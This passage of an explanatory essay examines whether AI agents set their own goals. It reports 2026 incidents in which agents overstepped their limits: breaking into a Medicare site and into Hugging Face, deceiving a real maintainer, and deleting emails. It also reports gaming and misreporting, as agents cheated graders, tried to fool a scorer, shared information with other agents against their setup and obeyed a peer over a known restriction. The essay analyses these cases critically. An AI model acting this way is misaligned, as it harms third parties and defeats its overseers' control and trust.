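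The agent's choices also depended on its instructions and notes. It explored its files only if the instructions encouraged it to, and then it often kept rereading the same ones. If it didn't record a finished task, it might propose it again in the next run. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice but didn't save the request, so the change didn't last.

In 2026, two studies repeated this kind of experiment on a larger scale. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models very short instructions, such as "Do what you want" or "You have no assigned task". Each agent had a folder of records from an invented public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing, and nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it. The records contained problems the agent could have worked on, including reviews awaiting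 a decision and gaps in the data.

Most of the agents did very little. They read the records in 96.9% of 1,800 open-ended runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 18.7%. When told to summarize the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs. Gemma 3 12B never produced anything in the open-ended runs, while Apertus 8B did so in 90% of them, though in about half of its runs it wrote only boilerplate. In almost a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. The agents had no way to ask for one, so some of the inactive ones may have been waiting.

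Both this study and Szeider's tested Claude Sonnet 4. It filled all its cycles with experiments or philosophy under Szeider's instructions, but under the shorter instructions it produced something in 32.2% of runs, typically a single summary, and then stopped. The comparison isn't exact, because Kozachek and Srivastava didn't count reflection as producing something. Still, the same model can look full of projects or nearly idle, depending on its instructions and whether it can finish.

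More capable models may be less passive. Kozachek and Srivastava later told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the built-in problems in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% for the other nine models. However, that instruction comes close to assigning a task.

The other study tested a more capable model for much longer. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes. Whenever an agent stopped, software prompted it to continue.

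The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes and used the rock for bowling. One drew a figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of past figures to avoid repeating itself. Another celebrated a juggling record of 50 cycles, then worked out that the cubes had never really been in the air. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Unable to stop altogether, some agents occasionally answered the prompt to continue with a single full stop.

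The agents also learned from what they did. When Cloos and colleagues later asked them to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point, they averaged 10.3 objects, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island. Six agents had discovered that a block goes much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain such behaviour, because this island wasn't in the models' training data.

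They are right about memorised examples. But learning to throw higher shows that an agent has found a better way to pursue its goal, and gives little evidence of where the goal came from. These agents also had a file describing them as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. Running agents without the file, as Cloos and colleagues did in five further cases, can test how much the description matters, but it can't remove the influence of training.

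An agent may keep acting without a usable task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that interrupted agents partway through simulated jobs and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents often carried on, apparently because the record of their earlier steps suggested what to do next. Continued activity is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a goal.

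Some developers also plan for idle time. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work without being given a task when its user has been away for half an hour. It chooses from routines that its developers built in for checking and improving its own set-up, under a policy that forbids payments and publishing.

### Moltbook

The most famous apparent case of agents acting on their own initiative occurred on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, practising a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Many people took this as a sign of emerging machine intelligence.

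The agents had human owners, however. An owner typically writes files that set out an agent's personality and posting habits, and software runs the agent every few hours to read and post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that owners thereby determine what an agent "believes" and discusses, though some give it more latitude than others. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a rule file containing the instruction "When in doubt, do not act," which would make an agent seem timid whatever model it ran on.

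Other agents seem to take initiative. In a post reproduced in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), an agent says it fixes one small problem for its owner at 3 a.m. every day, and urges other agents not to ask permission to be helpful. According to the paper, the agent's sense of time came from its wake-up schedule and its vocabulary from its identity files.

Owners could also prompt a post directly. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate these posts from scheduled ones by their timing. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours average 4 hours and give a ratio of about 0.2. Gaps of 15 minutes, 15 minutes, 30 minutes, 7 hours and 12 hours also average 4 hours, but give a ratio above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

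Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group and 54.8% into the human-influenced group. Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None of these first posts came from an agent that clearly kept to a schedule. One theme, agents' talk of "my human", came from the platform's suggestions for what to post.

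Li's main check on this method is weak. Moltbook shut down for 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents in again. Li reports that human-influenced agents came back first, but contradicts this elsewhere by saying that the share of autonomous agents was high after the restart because these agents resumed before people returned.

Even a perfect version of the method would measure only whether somebody had prompted a particular post. If an owner told an agent to preach Crustafarianism every four hours, its posts would look autonomous. They would be operationally autonomous, since nobody intervened while the agent wrote them, but the owner would still have chosen their subject.

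Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, studied Moltbook agents over several months. They measured how much an agent's posts varied within a week, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. The agents' posts also became more alike over their first weeks on the site, while Reddit users' posts did not.

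Some agents' posts stayed varied, and in interviews their owners often said they valued novelty and supplied fresh material. One had discussed books with his agent at length and said he "gave my agent a library card". Another noticed that his agent kept responding to food affordability, so he widened its scope to include finance. Lai and colleagues interviewed only 11 owners and didn't run an experiment, so they can't show that the owners' efforts caused the variety. A narrowing range of topics also doesn't rule out goal autonomy, since people with strong interests return to the same subjects too.

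### Choosing a goal or continuing a pattern

The agents in these experiments may have chosen goals within limits that people had set, or they may have continued patterns from training. Human writing contains plenty of hobby projects and speculation about machine minds, so a model without a task might produce more of the same. Szeider finds the training explanation the most plausible for his results.

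These readings can both be true, because an agent can make a goal its own even if the goal came from training. The important question is how the agent treats the goal.

Asking an AI agent what it would do without a task isn't a reliable way to find out. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models gave answers including world domination and self-preservation when asked which goal they would pursue if nobody controlled them. As the paper's title indicates, such self-descriptions change when researchers retrain the models. They may reflect a model's current tendencies, but they don't show that it has chosen a goal.

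It would be more informative to change the agent's situation. Suppose researchers copied Szeider's o3 agent, with all its notes, halfway through its work on ants, and changed one thing for each copy:

| Change | If the agent is trying to invent a useful new algorithm | If it is continuing the pattern of a research project |
|---|---|---|
| Reword its instructions without changing their meaning | It keeps the project | It may switch to something the new wording suggests |
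| Show it that someone published the same algorithm years ago | It looks for a different idea | It moves on to the next step of its plan |
| Give it a finished program for testing the algorithm | It uses the program | It writes its own program anyway |

Nachkov and colleagues' small model would probably do badly on the first test, because its choices depended so much on its prompt. More capable models might pass all three. A sceptic could reply that they had only learned a richer pattern, since researchers in books and articles also abandon ideas that someone else has already published. But the more reliably a model responds to whatever is relevant to a goal, the less our predictions depend on whether we say it has the goal or imitates someone who does. Those who tie goals to self-maintenance would still deny that the goal was the agent's own.

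Passing these tests wouldn't establish goal autonomy either, because the agent might be pursuing the algorithm only to obey the instruction to explore. To check this, the operator could withdraw the instruction, tell the agent it was free to stop, and give it an easy way to do so. If the agent carried on, the project would no longer depend on the instruction, though it might still serve some trained-in goal, such as producing finished work.

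Goal autonomy also requires the ability to revise a final goal. The juggling agent came closest to this when it rejected a record that nobody had asked it to set, but it was only applying a stricter standard to the same activity. Stronger evidence would be an agent that continued a project after its operator invited it to stop, then later dropped the project because it had come to think something else was more worthwhile.

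## What it shows when agents go beyond their task

In 2026, agents working on assigned tasks broke into websites, deceived people and ignored limits they could state correctly. There are three possible explanations. An agent may have filled gaps in its instructions, pursued a trained-in goal that its instructions didn't mention, or formed a final goal of its own. Only the last would be evidence of goal autonomy. The first two often go together, because how an agent fills a gap depends partly on its training.

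### The agent that ran right

Training can produce a goal that nobody assigned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

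A later test, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that the coin mattered little to an agent trained this way. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better just because it was better at staying alive.

The researchers rewarded exactly what they wanted. But in the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same 10 points, so the agent couldn't tell from the rewards which one they were for, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

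Suppose the coin is in a random place in 2 levels out of every 100. Over those 100 levels, a player that always seeks the coin earns 1,000 points. One that just runs right earns about 991, with 980 from the ordinary levels and 11 from the other two, if it bumps into the coin there 55% of the time. The two scores differ by less than 1%. Yet when Langosco and colleagues trained agents with 2% of coins in random places, the agents became much better at pursuing the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

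Langosco and colleagues judge whether an agent has a goal, such as running right, by its behaviour. Let *τ* be the path an agent takes through a level. They compare the probability of *τ* if the agent is pursuing some reward, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*), with its probability if the agent is a device that isn't optimising anything, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*). An agent has learned the wrong goal if *p*<sub>agt</sub>(*τ*) is greater than *p*<sub>dev</sub>(*τ*) on average but the agent earns little of the reward it was supposed to seek. By this standard, the CoinRun agent has a goal, although it never chose that goal over collecting coins. It had no goal autonomy, and its makers hadn't intended the goal either.

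In another of their games, agents earned points only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Training had so consistently rewarded collecting keys as a means of opening chests that the agent kept collecting them even when the extra keys were worthless.

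### Trained-in goals in language models

A reward can also reinforce the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software. The agent obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. OpenAI then reviewed a training run that contributed to one of its internal research models. Attempts at complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or for the grading code, became more common during the run, and training reinforced them.

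OpenAI found a second tendency that more closely resembles the CoinRun case. It trains some agents to work in teams but intends most to work alone. During the same run, agents without team tools increasingly found ways to share information with each other. OpenAI believes this came from the team training. If so, the agents learned to cooperate where it was allowed and kept doing so where it wasn't, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right.

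OpenAI's evidence is weaker than the evidence from CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels and showed that the agent's goal changed with them. OpenAI reports that a behaviour became more common during training and offers a plausible cause. It was also investigating its own product. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to check after such incidents whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

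### Gaps in the instructions

Some cases of agents going beyond their task can be explained without a hidden goal. Mint reports that in September 2026, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for reviewer Matt Robb's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb had set a permission to "Always", which allowed Muse to do this, but he thought it would still ask him about offers.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) argues that such gaps are built into most agent software. People authorise a task in ordinary language, while the software checks permissions one operation at a time. Nothing checks whether a long series of permitted operations adds up to what the person wanted.

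Huang also describes a case that looked like defiance but probably wasn't. A researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Her instruction was clear, but the agent's memory system dropped it, so the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Before concluding that an agent has overridden a restriction, one therefore has to check that the agent still had it.

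Instructions can also encourage bad behaviour without asking for it. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it under the project's rule that a human must answer for each contribution. The agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives. According to Shambaugh, the agent's anonymous operator later said that the agent's job was to improve scientific software and that nobody had told it to attack him. But the operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right.

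If the operator was telling the truth, the agent attacked because it applied a vague and combative description to a situation the operator hadn't considered. That supports the first explanation, though it relies on the word of the operator, who had a reason to play down their own part. The case gives little support to the third explanation, since a personality file that favours standing one's ground is enough to explain the quarrel.

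### The British tests

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets AI models attack simulated networks to test how well they can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it ran seven models on two such networks, for a total of 122 runs. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI told the agents to break into three connected environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they couldn't. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but hadn't told them explicitly what else they could or couldn't do online.

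In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Live Science reports that in the most serious cases, an agent created fake identities, tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and tried to manipulate its maintainer. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

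The lack of instructions about internet use was a gap, and AISI considers it a possible contributing cause of the agents' behavior. Some tasks were also misconfigured, which made them difficult or impossible and gave the agents a reason to look outside the simulated network. But a human tester with the same instructions would probably have understood that permission to attack that network didn't include permission to deceive a stranger.

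The differences between models suggest that the gap is only part of the explanation. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took none. Unless Mythos 5 ran far more often than the rest, the models must have differed in how they filled the gap. Training is the obvious possible cause, although a more capable model may also find more things to try.

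None of this suggests that the agents had a new final goal. They were still trying to retrieve the data AISI had told them to find, so deceiving the maintainer was an instrumental goal. An incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, doesn't suggest a new final goal either. A model broke into a real website, which it mistook for part of the exercise because the site had the same name as the test's fictional target. Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

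### A research task in Australia

The Medicare case is harder to classify. An OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines during an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), it gained unauthorised access to a government website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

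The known restriction in this case came from the website. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent first used the site normally and broke in after the site refused it certain information. Marles said at the time that the agent's contacts with three other official sites appeared to be "entirely normal".

Later evidence makes the break-in look less like an isolated mistake. In October, OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government sites (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). A timeline based on documents the government released on 23 November shows that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it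 turned to the Medicare site (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*). According to the timeline, the agent also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

A defender of the first explanation could say that a request for statistics leaves open which sources to use and what to do when a site refuses access. Degioanni's idea that agents fill in blanks fits this fairly well. But few people who ask for statistics mean to authorise a break-in, and the agent tried a second agency after failing at the first, which fits a trained tendency to keep going until it has an answer. To choose between these explanations, one would need to know exactly what OpenAI told the agent and whether a clear instruction to respect access controls would have stopped it.

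The third explanation has the least support. From start to finish, the agent was looking for figures that would answer a question OpenAI had set.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after its own tests, which bear on whether such behaviour is a general tendency. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Live Science that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. OpenAI set the tasks and limits in these tests, and the model sometimes acted without seeking the authorisation it needed.

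A fault that shows up across a model's tests is more likely to come from the model than from one badly worded prompt, so this evidence favours the second explanation over the first. But Jain's statement doesn't identify a goal behind the model's behaviour. Training might have given it the goal of finishing the job, or it might just have misjudged what its permission covered, as an overeager employee can.

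### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a set of problems called ExploitGym. In each problem, the agent must attack a particular program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", to prove that it succeeded. The agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

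*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

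Many of these agents had impossible problems. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Agents there soon worked out their flags without using the specified weaknesses. Submitting these flags would have been enough, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

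The first explanation doesn't account for why the agents broke the restriction, because they knew that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. The instructions did have one important gap, since they gave the agents no good way out of an impossible problem. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising such problems and stopping. This gap explains why the agents were stuck, but not why they preferred breaking a known restriction to giving up.

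A trained-in goal of getting a passing score explains much more. These agents already had the flag but kept working for days to get past a check they only imagined. If they had cared only about finding the flag, they would have stopped once they had it, and if they had cared about demonstrating the specified weakness, a faked demonstration would have been useless to them. An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced similar cheating, which makes this explanation more plausible.

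The agents may have got the aim of passing from their instructions, which mentioned failure. But the same instructions ruled out the means they used, so something else must have led them to put passing ahead of the restriction.

The evidence is limited because Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the agents' training and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that model. They also hadn't had time to check the classification of motives in detail. The agents' tendency to attack depended a lot on their circumstances. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public models, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

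Similar behavior has occurred outside ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents turned an outside wiki into a message board to share tips on cheating in other tests. When agents working on different tests behave in similar ways, the cause is more likely to lie in their shared training than in an oversight in one set of instructions.

### Whether the agents formed a goal of their own

One part of the Hugging Face case does look like a new goal. Many agents worked for what they called the "collective", helping agents with different problems even when this did nothing for their own scores. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. One agent hesitated to end its run because it still had a very large budget, but agreed when others urged it to.

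The agents often sacrificed less than it seems. That agent reasoned that it might already have little to lose, because it believed the scorer would disqualify it. Others may have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. But some agents shared discoveries with no apparent benefit to themselves, and a few described this as altruistic.

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents had carried over habits from team training. If so, helping peers was like collecting useless keys. Cooperation had helped the agents complete tasks, and they kept cooperating when it no longer helped with their own. They may even have come to seek cooperation for its own sake, which would make it a final goal. But the agents wouldn't have set that goal, so it wouldn't show goal autonomy.

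Goal autonomy would also require that an agent can reconsider such goals for good reasons, and the evidence that agents can do this is mixed. One agent recognised that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. When another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first dropped its objection and treated the message as authorisation. It let an agent with no authority over it decide what it did, which is nearly the opposite of self-direction.

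Other agents refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical. When one proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first agent dropped it. These refusals are the best evidence that some of the agents could judge their actions by a standard other than the score. That standard probably came from training, though that alone wouldn't stop it from being the agents' own. Still, the agents were refusing a means of raising the score, which doesn't show that they had rejected the goal itself.

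Hundreds of agents divided up the work of the attack and kept it going for days without human help, so they had extensive operational autonomy. But they still had a principal, because OpenAI kept its authority over them even while it failed to notice what they were doing.

To support the third explanation, we would need to see an agent keep attacking after it had learned that this couldn't improve anybody's score, and for a purpose that its instructions and training couldn't explain. But the agent that had coordinated much of the cheating sent other agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in its test, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues.

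## Who answers for an autonomous system, and whether one should be free of any principal

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and the agents own nothing a court could take. Someone who loses money in such an attack may want compensation and somebody to blame, but whoever pays need not be at fault, just as a father who pays for a window his daughter broke may have done nothing wrong himself.

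### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible. Ordinarily, a machine's maker answers for bad design and its operator answers for misuse, because each knows roughly what the machine will do and can control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may do things neither could have predicted. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold people responsible for behaviour they couldn't predict or control. Society would therefore have to stop using such machines or accept a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't close.

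Suppose a delivery robot learns to save time by cutting across a playground and knocks over a child. Its maker never programmed the short cut, and the shop that uses the robot didn't know about it. But the maker knew the robot would pick up habits nobody had checked, and sold it anyway. In many countries, the owner of a tiger has to pay for any injuries it causes, however good the cage was. A similar rule for learning machines, which are also unpredictable, would compensate the child's family. It wouldn't show that anyone deserved blame, so Matthias's gap is harder to close for blame than for compensation.

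The law professor Daniel Gervais and his co-author John Nay deny that autonomy alone creates a gap, according to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*. Courts can't look inside a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, and they attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay think courts could also treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional and attribute it to a developer or user. Courts would consider, among other things, how far the agent departed from its directions and how persistently it pursued its objective. Matthias would still ask whether the developer or user could have prevented the act.

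### An airline's chatbot and a California law

The best-known ruling on the subject is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused a refund.

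Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

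The case doesn't test Matthias's argument, because the airline could easily have foreseen the mistake and checked for it. The correct policy was on the same website. This tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by asserting that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the whole supply chain, from the developer of the underlying model to the business that uses it, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

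AB 316 leaves other defences in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The legislature later added wording that expressly protects these defences.

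The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) illustrates AB 316 with a hypothetical company that skips safety tests on its navigation software. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and injures a pedestrian. Under the law, the company can't argue in its defense that the AI decided to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to show that the design or testing was flawed.

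If the company had run every reasonable test and nobody could have foreseen the failure, it could still use those facts to defend itself against a negligence claim. Matthias had this situation in mind, and AB 316 doesn't change it. The pedestrian might win under product liability law, which can apply to a defective product even if its maker was careful, but AB 316 doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay.

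The law was mostly a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI. According to the California Assembly, defendants in AI cases had relied on other arguments, such as free speech. It is unclear whether any court has applied the statute. One prominent case, over harm that a family attributed to a Character.AI chatbot, settled before the court decided the main claims (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*).

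AB 316 also matters for systems without a principal, because it applies to people who developed or used an AI system whether or not they still have authority over it. Someone who set up an agent to run a public archive and then signed away her right to instruct it could still be a defendant if the agent published a libel. She couldn't defend herself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

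### Why holding people liable may not be enough

The tribunal and the legislature both placed responsibility on people and companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that this won't be enough once millions of agents are at work. They imagine a user who lets an assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his home because one of the agents had routed his traffic through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the route.

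To hold a person liable for what an AI system does, the law first has to trace the system's action to that person. Arbel and colleagues call this *thin identity* and compare it to the rules that make banks find out who their customers are. But that person may be abroad, dead or penniless, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, they write, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company can't know every employee's intentions or watch everybody all the time, while the employee can choose not to kill. Similarly, checking every decision an AI agent makes could cost more than the agent saves.

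They therefore want penalties that apply to the agents themselves. These would work even on an agent that isn't conscious, as long as it pursues a goal, learns that a fine would set the goal back, and adjusts what it does.

A penalty also has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom people confuse, so Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either one gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. *Thick identity* means dividing agents into units that match their goals, which is difficult when one model may run a thousand agents.

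Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and defend itself in court. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. An AI manager would hold the certificate and could give other agents limited permissions. Since agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, the manager would have a reason to share control only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with stable goals, so fines could influence their behavior.

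An A-corp would have a great deal of operational autonomy, but its owners could still become its principals by giving it instructions. It could also have as little money as the people it was meant to supplement. Suppose an A-corp can gain $10,000 by breaking a rule and has a 5% chance of getting caught. A fine has to exceed $200,000 to deter it, because 5% of $200,000 is $10,000. If the A-corp owns only $50,000, its expected loss is at most $2,500, so it breaks the rule. The law could require it to hold more capital or buy insurance, but much of the deterrence would come from those requirements.

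Agents may also respond to an expected penalty by concealing what they did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scoring program to disqualify them and were looking for a way to fool it. Human employees do this too, so it isn't a decisive objection, but an agent that responds to penalties won't necessarily obey the law.

### Whom people hold responsible

Courts partly rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, therefore studied how ordinary people judge harms involving AI. In five online experiments, British and American participants read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

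In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had told the system to make money and that the system had chosen to do it by hacking. On average, they gave the AI 80 for causing the losses and the user 42. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had chosen the goal and the means:

| Who chose | Causing the losses: AI | Causing the losses: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
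| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants held the user mainly responsible only when the user had asked for the hacking. The AI's freedom to choose the means shifted responsibility from the user to the AI, but whether it had also chosen its own goal made no significant difference. In the last version, the AI decided for itself to seek power and then to get money for that purpose, which is close to goal autonomy. Participants judged it much as they judged the AI that was making money for its user.

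People judged humans and machines differently, though. The third experiment reversed the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose hacking, participants rated the person above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30. Even when the AI had specifically told the person to hack, participants held the person more responsible. Carro and Lagnado suggest this may be because people expect a human, but not a machine, to be able to refuse an order.

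The fourth experiment added a developer, who had either skipped security tests or released the system despite worrying results. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both cases, even though the AI was autonomous. They held the user less responsible than before, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

In the last experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description lowered the average rating of the user as a cause from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing as before. The two figures come from separately recruited groups, and all five experiments used variations on one invented story. Still, such a large drop suggests that a defendant could benefit from describing an AI system as many interacting parts. Jurors could still think that the AI acted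 autonomously, even though AB 316 would stop the defendant from arguing it.

### The case against fully autonomous systems

There might be systems that people shouldn't build even if somebody always paid for the damage. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They put these agents at the top of a five-level scale. At the first level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it picks tools and how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop.

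This is operational autonomy with no effective restriction on the means. It isn't goal autonomy, because even the sample code for the top level starts with a user's request. It also doesn't require anyone to give up authority over the agent, although Mitchell and colleagues fear that people could lose the ability to exercise that authority.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks grow as people hand over control. A model may pick the wrong tool at one step, and over many steps such mistakes build on one another. For example, if each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-step job has only about a 37% chance of finishing without an error. A criminal who hijacks an agent can use it to steal confidential information, then find more victims with that information. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about people's safety, since an agent that can run any code might override human control.

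They accept that some benefits also grow with autonomy. An agent that guides a blind person through busy staircases is more useful if it needs less guidance itself. But they see no value in giving machines agency for its own sake, because AI systems are not known to have the mental states that philosophers usually associate with agency. They prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, over which people keep some control.

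Semi-autonomous systems are hard to identify in practice. Many ordinary coding agents now write and run code, so their classification depends on the constraints around them. Mitchell and her co-authors all worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked about 17 months after the paper appeared. Those agents were semi-autonomous by design, because OpenAI had meant to isolate them and had given them explicit limits, but they got past both the isolation and the limits. The attack supports the warning about overriding human control. It also shows that keeping an agent semi-autonomous requires somebody to test whether its constraints hold.

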